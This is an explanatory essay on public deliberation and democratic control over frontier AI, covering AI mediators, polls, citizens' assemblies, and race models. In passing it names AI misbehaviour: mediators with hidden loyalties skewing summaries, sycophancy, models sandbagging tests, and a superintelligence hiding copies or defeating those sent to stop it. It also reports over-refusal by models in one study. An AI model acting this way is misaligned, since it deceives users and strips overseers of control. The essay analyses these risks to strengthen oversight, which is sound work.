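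Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. During deliberation they became open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. The announcement includes approving quotes from executives at Cohere and Meta but does not mention any product changes. Representatives of both companies and two members of Congress attended a symposium that the lab held with the Hoover Institution in December, so the organisers have access to people who could act on what participants say.

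Companies have good commercial reasons to ask such questions. A bank's customers will not use an agent that moves their money without permission. But a company has less reason to ask whether it should build its next model, who should be able to shut that model down, or whether its founder should control half the votes, because the answers could leave it with less money or power.

### How does AI mediation work?

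Most of these exercises were small because deliberation is expensive. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide (*How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*). *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) says that each typically involves only 50 to 200 people. It argues that AI could help many more people take part by prompting them to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and keeping the discussion civil.

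The best-known AI mediator is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several statements that the group might support.
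3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and chooses a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts.
6. The members choose between the final statements.

In one experiment, British participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Group members were also less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators were participants with no special training, so a professional might have done better. The group members also never spoke to each other, so they could learn that a compromise existed without hearing from anyone it would hurt.

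*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to restore some of that human contact. An AI interviewed people about their lives and their views on work-related policies, such as a much higher minimum wage. Other participants could then explore a chart of everyone's predicted views and listen to clips from the interviews. In a randomised experiment, 181 people all faced decisions that went against their wishes. Those who had used the chart considered the process more legitimate and had more respect for people who disagreed, but they were not consistently more willing to talk to those people.

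Perceived legitimacy matters for any public decision about AI, because the people who lose have to accept the result. But it is valuable only when the process deserves it, since a ruler could also use a deliberation tool to make people content with a decision they had no influence over.

Enríquez and colleagues also warn that language models lean towards Western values, tend to tell users what they want to hear and often leave minority opinions out of summaries. If 10,000 people contribute, hardly anyone will read enough of the original comments to notice an omission. Whoever supplies the AI mediator could exploit this by making it summarise some opinions more favourably than others, which would be another use for the hidden loyalties that Forethought fears. Enríquez and colleagues would therefore let AI support discussion but keep it away from formal decisions.

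Some governments have already begun using AI this way. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that Washington, D.C. began using a platform from Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 2025. People first consider a topic alone, then answer an AI's questions about their reasoning. They can see how other people's opinions are distributed, and the AI suggests further questions to keep the discussion going.

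### Can an AI agent deliberate for someone?

A mediator saves the organisers time, but participants still have to read, write and come back. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested AI agents that deliberate in place of the people they represent.

On the Habermolt website, an AI agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file called its memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks for open discussions and joins any it judges it has enough information about. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements other agents have proposed and may add one of its own. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner by comparing every pair of statements. The user can change the agent's memory, opinions or rankings at any time, and the website recalculates the result. The website also sends the user a weekly email about something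 the agent may have got wrong.

By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents, and Low and colleagues had found three problems. One was that the agents sounded alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions, so the opinions may have come from the language model rather than the user. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

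The winning statements also tended to be bland. Suppose two agents want licences for powerful AI, two want no new rules, and one wants AI "to be developed responsibly", which the other four all rank second. The vague statement beats each of the others three to two in a head-to-head vote, though it gives a government almost no guidance. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement and found that no method was best both at representing the agents and at producing statements specific enough to act on.

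That trade-off may be weaker than it appears, because the two AI judges used to measure it disagreed about how well the statements represented the agents. One judge rated the most specific method's statement as more representative of an agent than a simple baseline's in 26% of cases, and the other did so in 87%.

The most serious problem was that users hardly ever checked their agents. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only 8 revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many had probably stopped paying attention. An agent is a representative instead of a simulation because its user can correct it, but that ability does little good if nobody uses it. When a user did correct an agent's memory, the change affected future discussions but left earlier mistakes in place.

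In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers ran much larger tests, starting with AI-generated characters in place of people. In 1,000 simulated discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the representatives produced some interesting ideas, such as protection for agents that report other agents' misconduct. But they agreed at the earliest opportunity every time. Real people would not always agree that quickly, so the researchers switched to a task with built-in conflict, dividing a budget among four priorities.

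They measured a character's influence by how close the final budget was to the one it wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

For example, if a character wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity would be 80.

In nearly 6,000 discussions, characters got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on a Mistral model. Giving each person an agent is therefore not equivalent to giving each person a vote, because people who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it would have a larger say. The companies that make the models could also affect the outcome. Another 53 discussions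 failed because models refused to discuss biological research, so a developer's safety rules can also determine what the public can debate.

The researchers then tested the system on 746 Americans. Each person tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to represent them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, they rated joining the discussion 7.6, sending an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

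Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation on a detailed questionnaire, but only about half of it on a simple ten-point scale. Agents did better on perceived fairness, where the difference between using an agent and participating directly was not statistically significant. However, direct participation meant debating four AIs, and the experiment did not include a discussion among people. Participants who were asked to imagine one split evenly on whether they would prefer it to using an agent.

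Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds as well as collect their opinions. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them, so people can apparently learn something even from a discussion they weren't in. Since the single AI also changed people's budgets, some of the change may have come from just thinking about the question.

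The researchers suggest that agents could represent the public in discussions of information that companies and governments must keep confidential. This would be useful for AI policy because much of the evidence about frontier models is secret. But the people represented could not check what their agents had learned or whether the company had told the agents the whole truth. In the experiment, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating such a system.

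### Do ordinary polls give different answers?

Ordinary polls in 2026 asked more directly about the pace of AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five of them:

| Pollster and month | Answer | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
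| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

A majority was worried about the pace in every poll, but its size depended on the question. CBS News and Quinnipiac ran polls within about a week of each other that asked about slowing down, and got answers 22 points apart. In the CBS poll, 12% wanted companies to stop, and in Quinnipiac's, 30% did. Quinnipiac's wording made the pause sound temporary and gave a reason for it. Someone could consistently support that and oppose an indefinite slowdown, so the gap does not prove that people were answering at random, but it does show that neither figure should be quoted as the public's settled view.

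Eight in ten Americans also want AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of adults supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system, a general power it does not have. Only 9% thought regulations drafted by the industry would mainly protect the public.

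AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found the strongest support for controlling AI. In its survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful AI and 82% wanted conditions on the development of AI smarter than humans. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and it asked whether people agreed with statements in favour of control. Such questions tend to exaggerate support, because some people agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. An off-switch also seems to have no drawbacks. People might answer differently if they knew that hospitals depended on the system, or if they had to decide who would control the switch.

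Pollsters can test how firm such opinions are by mentioning a downside. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh regulation against the American lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most still preferred stricter rules. Their support is therefore harder to dismiss as a reaction to a question that mentioned no downside, though they had only a sentence or two from which to judge what falling behind might mean.

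The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives survey respondents a briefing and arguments from both sides. The questionnaire for its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explained how AI had developed before asking about specific proposals. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the university, 59% to 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% wanted AI that makes important decisions about people to pass a government test before anyone could use it.

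These respondents understood that regulation has costs, since most found the arguments against it persuasive, but they supported it anyway. Support for rules therefore survives at least some reflection. But each respondent read the arguments alone and could not question anyone, so this was a better-informed poll rather than a deliberation.

Comparing the polls with the Swiss assembly and the industry-wide forum can't establish whether deliberation makes people less worried about AI. The assembly asked for new institutions and did not call for a halt, and the forum's participants became more open to risky uses with safeguards. But neither group was asked the pollsters' question about whether AI companies should slow down. The differences could come from the questions, the countries or the people who volunteered. Testing how deliberation affects opinions about the pace of AI development would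 require asking the pollsters' question in a deliberative poll with a control group.

### Did anyone ask about superintelligence?

None of the deliberative exercises covered who should control superintelligence. Stanford's October poll was about a state law on automated decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta asked participants how chatbots should behave, and the industry-wide forum was about how agents should behave.

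The Swiss members could choose their own issues, and their wish to limit AI's autonomy applies to superintelligence as well as existing systems. When the survey before the assembly asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, the Swiss government came first with 31%, but 27% did not know, and only 6% chose technology companies. Global Dialogues asked whether AI should make decisions in place of people, which is close to asking whether people should hand over control to AI. Neither project asked which people should command a system far more capable than any human, or who should be able to remove them.

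The AI Policy Institute asked respondents about AI smarter than humans, but they did not deliberate. Anthis and colleagues had agents representing invented characters discuss how to control swarms of AI. When real people took part, they divided budgets among safety priorities.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments, so neither could keep the question off the agenda. This independence would not by itself oblige anyone to follow the assembly's answer.

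## Can a deliberative body bind those who control superintelligence?

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, distinguish between "democratic inputs" and "democratic control". Whoever invites the public's input has already chosen the question and which decisions the answers can affect. Suppose a company asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should discuss elections, and 900 of them say it shouldn't build its next model. The company can follow all their advice on elections and still build the model. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* similarly criticizes OpenAI's 2023 call for democratic experiments as an example of democratic tools that give AI legitimacy without real accountability.

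Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, a former White House adviser, think the public should first decide whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence. They point to human cloning as a technology that people chose to hold back. If the public chose to go ahead, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones, because they expect investors' billions to set a private company's agenda whatever its charter says. Their evidence is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, when employees threatened to leave en masse. A better charter may not solve this problem, since an assembly that dismissed Altman would have faced the same threat.

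### How much authority does a process have?

Ovadya and colleagues grade public processes by how much of a decision each one takes from the "unilateral authority", the company or government that would otherwise decide alone.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority alone | A company writes its own rules on how far its AI may go to persuade people |
| L1 | The authority, after hearing from the public | Anthropic's public constitution; Meta's forums on chatbots |
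| L2 | The public writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | Anthropic's exercise, if it had set its criteria for accepting principles beforehand |
| L3 | The public, with no veto, as long as the decision is feasible and within the agreed subject | The same exercise, if Anthropic had bound itself to adopt the result |
| L4 | As at L3, and the process starts automatically when some condition is met | A binding review each time a company wants to release a new model |
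| L5 | The public also decides when and how such processes take place | A full system of checks and balances |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can grant power for a limited time, such as two years. All the AI consultations that Ovadya and colleagues grade were at L1. Deliberative polls would struggle to reach L2, which requires a finished decision, because they give participants no chance to draft proposals together, as Reber (2025) objects in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*.

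A higher level isn't always more democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which puts it at L4, but it wasn't designed to represent the public. Meta's forums were meant to be representative but had no power. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving a process more authority than its quality deserves, because a badly informed assembly with binding authority would commit everyone to a bad decision.

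The framework is less useful when an authority changes its mind. A founder with most of the votes could grant an assembly L3 powers in January and abolish them in June. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask whether the authority can bind itself, technically and legally. For superintelligence, a company's ability to bind itself matters more than the level it announces.

### Why Ireland's voters had the last word

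Ireland is the usual example of a country where citizens' assemblies got results. Only a popular vote can change its constitution (Electoral Commission, *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care*, 2024), which banned abortion in almost all cases until 2018. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens chosen by lot spent five weekends on the subject, and 64% of them voted for abortion without restriction. A parliamentary committee studied their report and reached a similar view. In May 2018, 66% of voters voted to repeal the ban.

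The assembly's vote had no legal force. The prime minister, Leo Varadkar, first responded that he didn't know whether the public would go as far as the members had, and demonstrators carried signs telling him to listen to them. Courant, who watched every session, thinks politicians supported the assemblies for practical reasons (*Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms*, 2021). They needed voters' approval to amend the constitution, so it made sense to find out what a sample of voters would accept. Many also feared losing their seats over abortion.

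Irish politicians were more selective about which recommendations they accepted when they needed the public less. An earlier convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians prepared the way for same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015, but only three of its 40 recommendations went to a referendum. The members could choose two topics themselves, and one they chose was economic and social rights. The government rejected both recommendations they made on it.

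Jane Suiter, who helped design both bodies, says in Democracy Technologies' *Citizens Assemblies Not Made to Legislate* that it is an exaggeration to say they led directly to the two reforms. She thinks the bodies allowed politicians who personally opposed abortion to accept that other people should decide for themselves.

In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that had also begun with an assembly. *“No” in referendums on gender equality* reports that 67.7% voted against a wider definition of the family and 73.9% against a new article on care, on a turnout of 44.4%. The assembly had wanted the state to take reasonable measures to support care inside and outside the home, but the government's version only required the state to "strive to support" care within families. Mary Lou McDonald, the opposition leader, told VOA there was little point in holding an assembly and then ignoring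 it.

The weaker wording was probably only one of the causes. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, notes that the abortion assembly had a single clear question, that most people already wanted some change, and that voters could see the law the government planned to pass. In 2024 nobody had explained what a "durable relationship" was.

### What became of France's 149 proposals?

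Irish law required a public vote, but the members of France's citizens' convention had only President Emmanuel Macron's promise to submit their proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum. After the Yellow Vest protests, his government asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030. They worked for nine months at a cost of €6.7 million.

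Members of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate approved 149 measures, and Macron committed to 146 of them, according to the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. But the government's climate bill contained fewer than half, DW reported, and several members felt deflated before parliament debated it. The record looks better over a longer period. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the authorities had implemented 20% of the recommendations unchanged and another 51% in a modified form. Some of the modifications were large. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half.

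Berghmans (2024) calls the mandate ambiguous because there were filters in practice, and adds that arguably there should have been. IDDRI, a French policy institute, describes a dispute over whether the convention was a way to bypass parliament. Macron couldn't have kept his promise alone. A plan to put environmental protection into the constitution never reached voters because the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

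Courant describes two proposals that won a majority of votes but were not adopted. In 2004 the government of British Columbia promised in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its assembly proposed. It held the referendum, and 58% voted in favour, but the threshold was 60%. In 2012 a majority of Icelanders approved a new constitution that had begun with forums of citizens chosen by lot, and the next parliament refused to adopt it. A guaranteed vote does little to bind those in power if the government sets the threshold too high or parliament can disregard the result. Ireland's assembly on abortion was followed by a binding vote that needed only a simple majority, and public opinion was already moving towards the assembly's position.

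In the French study, the government was more responsive to detailed proposals than to vague ones, so an assembly on AI may have more influence if its members write detailed proposals. The government also preferred incentives to regulation, which is discouraging because a limit on what developers may build is regulation.

### Should parliaments do this work instead?

Most of the institutions that mattered in Ireland were old ones: a constitution, a parliamentary committee and a referendum. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He has five objections:

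1. The demand has weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real need to make something legitimate.
2. It duplicates institutions that already exist.
3. Participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so the public would overlook some problems and create others.
5. It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that concern its supporters.

He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

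His first objection is convincing for most software, since a company doesn't need a public mandate to redesign a spreadsheet. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for handing over a decision when it affects outsiders, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify doing so. A decision to build superintelligence easily meets all three conditions.

The objection that an assembly would duplicate existing institutions depends on what those institutions can do, and none of them yet has a general power to stop an American company from training a model. Himmelreich would strengthen them, and he is right that this is simpler than inventing a new body, which would need a law to give it authority anyway.

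Others think existing institutions are not enough. In *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, Noorman and Swierstra (2023) reply that people who want democracies to control AI from outside underestimate how much AI already influences democratic processes. Ovadya and colleagues add that developers understand their systems better than regulators do and can act sooner, and that politicians may want to concentrate power themselves.

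This last point is the best reason for an assembly. A head of government who wanted superintelligence for himself could appoint a friendly regulator, but he couldn't choose the members of an assembly drawn by lottery, and they would have no career for him to threaten. The most sensible arrangement would combine the two, giving a regulator the power to say no and letting an assembly decide when the regulator must use it.

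### Can the law give an assembly the last word?

Citizens chosen partly by lot already make binding decisions in criminal trials. When an American jury acquits someone, no judge or president can reverse the verdict. The jury gets this power from a constitution that politicians can't easily change. The jury also answers a narrow question, and court officers carry out the result.

An AI assembly would start with none of this. The US constitution sets out how people who exercise significant federal authority get their posts, and it doesn't provide for choosing them by lottery. Congress could probably avoid the problem by leaving the formal decision to an official who had to follow the assembly's answer or justify departing from it in court, which would be L2. But Congress would first need to be interested, and Reber describes a lack of interest among senior American decision-makers, under both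 Biden and Trump, in what deliberating citizens propose.

Without waiting for Congress, a company could give an assembly a veto over certain decisions by issuing a special share like the one Anthropic's trust holds. If nobody could change the share's terms without the assembly's consent, the founders couldn't simply take the veto back, and a court could enforce it. But this would bind only companies that volunteered.

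The law could also deal with Lazar and Pascal's worry about who sets the agenda. The German-speaking community of Belgium has a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot, which selects the subjects for later assemblies. Its parliament must respond to the recommendations, though it needn't accept them. A similar council could have an assembly consider whether to build superintelligence, even if every developer preferred a narrower topic such as chatbots.

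### What would the members need to see and understand?

An assembly that relied on whatever evidence developers volunteered might reason very well from a misleading file.

When a party withholds evidence, courts can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and, in some circumstances, assume that the missing evidence would have hurt that party. An assembly could have the same powers, along with its own technical auditors. If a developer refused to show that people could shut its model down, the members would proceed as if nobody could, which would give the developer a reason to disclose. The members still wouldn't learn what the developer itself doesn't know, and some evidence would be too useful to hackers to show to 100 people. A few members could inspect it in a secure room and tell the others whether the public summary was fair, but everyone else would have to trust them.

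The subject is also hard. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* quotes participants in one exercise whose comments showed they hadn't understood its purpose or the basic limits of language models, and blames the organisers for not explaining them. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would keep assemblies away from the most technical work, such as diagnosing why an AI system malfunctioned, which takes specialists and usually has to happen fast. Citizens are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether officials acted properly.

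That division is sound, but experts can still influence the values side by drafting the options. When the Irish assembly discussed climate change, Courant saw the chair and the expert advisers reject most of the changes members wanted to make to their ballot. One member complained that people had shouted "No" to suggestions without a count. Members of an AI assembly should be able to call their own experts and vote on what goes on the ballot.

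### Can deliberation keep up?

During an intelligence explosion, a citizens' assembly could deliberate about an AI model that is obsolete by the time the public votes. Ireland held its abortion referendum eighteen months after its assembly's first weekend on the subject. If AI capability doubled every month, it would double eighteen times in that period, roughly the increase in effective computing power from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

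Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes needn't be slow, and one of the teams OpenAI funded wrote guidelines for chatbots in only two weeks. But few people would accept a decision about superintelligence made that quickly.

Xiyue's better solution is to separate the slow decision from the fast one. Councillors decide in advance whether firefighters may break down a door, so nobody has to debate it during a fire. An assembly could likewise take most of a year to decide what officials may do in an emergency and what a developer must prove before it takes a dangerous step. Officials would then apply those limits within days, and an assembly could later review what they had done. The limits would only cover situations that somebody foresaw, so the members would also need to choose a default for the rest, such as stopping until they can meet.

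### Who would sit in a world assembly?

A binding decision in one country would leave most of the people affected without a say. If American citizens allowed a company to build superintelligence, Nigerians and Indonesians would live with the consequences too. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the British campaign group Connected by Data, describes five ways to involve the rest of the world.

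| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens review the results of AI summits and international scientific reports | Governments are already in the room, and the evidence is ready | Governments choose the subject |
| An independent global assembly on AI | It can ask whether to build superintelligence at all | It is slow and expensive, and nobody has to respond |
| Many local discussions with shared materials | It reaches far more people, in their own languages | Whoever combines the results has great influence over them |
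| A large online process that uses software to find agreement | It is fast and cheap | About a quarter of humanity is offline, and an AI company may supply the software |
| AI as an added topic in assemblies on other subjects | It uses bodies that already have funds and contacts | AI may get only a few hours |

The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose is closest to the second design. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* combines features of the first and third, with local deliberation that feeds into global forums on AI.

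The second design has been tried for climate change. A Global Assembly of 100 members met online in 2021. The organisers drew locations at random, weighted by population, and recruited people who lived nearby. The members presented a declaration at that year's climate summit in Glasgow, but no government had agreed to be bound by it.

An AI assembly chosen in the same way would have about four members from the United States and 17 or 18 each from China and India. That is fair to the world's population, but the United States has most of the computing power and would have to do much of the enforcing. Congress seems very unlikely to accept a ban from a body in which Americans held four seats. The Chinese government could quickly impose an assembly's decision on its developers, but would do so only if it agreed with the decision.

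None of the five designs therefore gets above L1 unless governments agree beforehand to act on the result. The countries that make the chips and host the data centres would have to sign a treaty before an assembly could have binding authority. Until then, the independent assembly is the best way to find out what people around the world think of superintelligence, and the summit review is the most direct way to reach anyone who could act.

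### May a model build its successor?

Suppose Halden, the imaginary company whose computers are in a neighbouring country, hasn't yet built a superintelligence, but its best model can do nearly all of the company's research. Halden wants to let the model design and train a much stronger successor, with people checking only a small part of the work. By law, Halden needs permission to do this, and an assembly of 100 citizens sets the conditions.

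| Question | Who should answer | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the successor worth having, and for what? | Citizens | The likely benefits, who would get them, and what happens without it |
| What chance of losing control is acceptable? | Citizens | Comparisons with risks that people already accept or forbid |
| How large is that chance? | Independent technical teams | The model, its training data and a full record of incidents |
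| Could the model hide a loyalty or do badly on tests deliberately? | Independent technical teams | Trials in which someone plants such behaviour and others look for it |
| Can people still shut everything down? | Engineers at Halden and the electricity company | A rehearsal |
| Who may command the successor, and who can dismiss them? | Citizens | Halden's charter, contracts and voting shares |

The question of which risk estimate to use when experts disagree belongs in both halves of the table. Suppose the citizens decide that the chance of losing control must be below 1 in 10,000, and three teams estimate it at 1 in 50, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. The middle estimate is within the limit, but the highest estimate and the average, about 1 in 150, are far above it. The teams can explain why they disagree, but they can't settle which figure should count, because that depends on how much people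 mind being wrong. The citizens have to choose that rule, preferably before they see the estimates.

Recruiting the members would take two or three months, and five or six weekends of hearings and discussion would take another four or five months, so the assembly would need to begin at least six to eight months before Halden applied. Once the assembly had set the conditions, a panel of thirty former members could meet over a couple of weekends each time a developer applied and decide whether the evidence met those conditions. Dario Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which could be enough time for the panel but not for a full assembly.

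A regulator in Halden's own country would enforce the answer. It could refuse the licence, ask a court to forbid the training run and suspend sales of Halden's existing models. Fines alone might not deter a company that expected to own a superintelligence, so the law should also make executives personally liable. The quickest way to enforce the answer would be to cut off the electricity, but the neighbouring government controls the supply and would have to agree in advance to do this.

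If Halden withheld evidence, the answer would be no by default. If it started training in secret, inspectors might notice the extra electricity use, or an engineer might report it. The law should protect anyone who reports. But Halden's computers already run at full capacity and a model does most of its engineers' work, so neither warning is certain. The regulator would also have to enforce the assembly's decision before the successor is finished, while Halden still needs other people's electricity, because a finished superintelligence might help the company hide copies or defeat the people sent to stop it.

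Halden could respond by moving its computers to a country whose government wanted the successor for itself. The assembly would have no authority there, and its own government might wonder whether it should have given Halden permission.

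## Can competition override what the public decides?

Suppose an assembly refuses Halden permission to build its successor and Halden obeys, but a company in another country builds one instead. The decision would have restricted Halden without protecting anyone. Competition could also keep the public from deciding at all, because officials who expected a foreign company to go ahead might never give an assembly the power to refuse. Both are examples of a race dynamic, the pressure on rivals to cut safety or consultation because each fears another will finish first.

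### How a rival undercuts a safety rule

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

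Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the rival can win only by going below s − Δ. Its options are:

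- undercut the leader, which is worth almost s − Δ
- let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e)

Undercutting pays if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can afford is therefore:

min(1, Δ/e)

With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the public demands a safety level of 0.8 but the law binds only the leader, the rival can win with a level just under 0.6. Winning is then worth almost 0.6 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.4, so the rival undercuts the leader. If e fell to 0.25, letting the leader win would also be worth 0.6, so the rival would gain nothing by undercutting and the mandate would hold. It would also hold if the law bound both teams.

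| Rule | e | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Leader | 60% |
| At least 0.8, for the leader only | 0.5 | Rival | Just over 40% |
| At least 0.8, for the leader only | 0.25 | Leader | 20% |
| At least 0.8, for both | 0.5 | Leader | 20% or less |

The one-sided mandate makes the team it binds lose the race, but it still makes a disaster less likely because the rival can now win without cutting its own precautions as far. Someone who mainly feared an accident might accept that result, but not someone who mainly feared the rival. The reduction in risk depends on there being only two teams, since a third could take fewer precautions than the second. When the law binds both teams, the leader can choose almost complete safety because the rival can't undercut it by going below the required safety level of 0.8.

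More competitors generally increase the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and both the enmity between teams (e) and the maximum capability are 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the chance rises to 67% and 83%. This complicates democratic control, because an assembly needs to know how far developers have got, but anything it publishes also informs their rivals. Inspectors could report to the assembly in confidence, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another.

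The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Each team chooses its precautions once, and all teams mind losing equally. No team can steal the leader's work, sabotage it or decide not to build the AI. Customers never punish a company for an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. The paper applies the model to a windfall clause, a company's promise to share extremely large profits. Such a promise could reduce e, because the other teams lose less if the winner has to share its profits.

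The model also leaves out the public. The value of e measures how much the teams mind losing, and a chief executive may mind coming second far more than citizens would, even though citizens would share the disaster.

### Does racing defeat itself?

Some American politicians and AI executives argue that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind this view for the sake of argument. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive.

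If a superintelligence could defeat any army and make nuclear weapons useless, a country that tried to build one first would face three dangers. Its rivals might attack its data centres before it finished, to protect their nuclear deterrent. If it did finish, it might lose control of the system, which would probably have to improve so fast to outrun every rival that there would be little time for safety work. Even if the country kept control, the few people who commanded the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and this would destroy the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

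A race would also exclude the public long before anyone won it. Katzke and Futerman expect governments to develop superintelligence "quickly, in secret, and without public input", and Rendall and colleagues also think racing promotes secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy may not even protect the project, because rivals will keep up if they can steal its research and will have more reason to attack if they can't.

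Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these numbers, a country could keep to an agreement even if inspections were quite unreliable.

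The conclusion is sensitive to those numbers. If racing alone were worth 9 and a race between both countries were worth 5 to each, a country would need to be 83% sure that its rival would hold back before it did the same. If racing alone were worth more than 10, both would race even if each were certain that the other would hold back. A president who expected to control superintelligence and use it well might see the situation as this second case, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

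The threat of a worse disaster doesn't necessarily stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which rivals press on however large the catastrophe they risk, because a shared catastrophe cancels out of the calculation. If a rival is going to build the same dangerous system anyway, a country that holds back faces the same risk of disaster and also loses the prize if all goes well.

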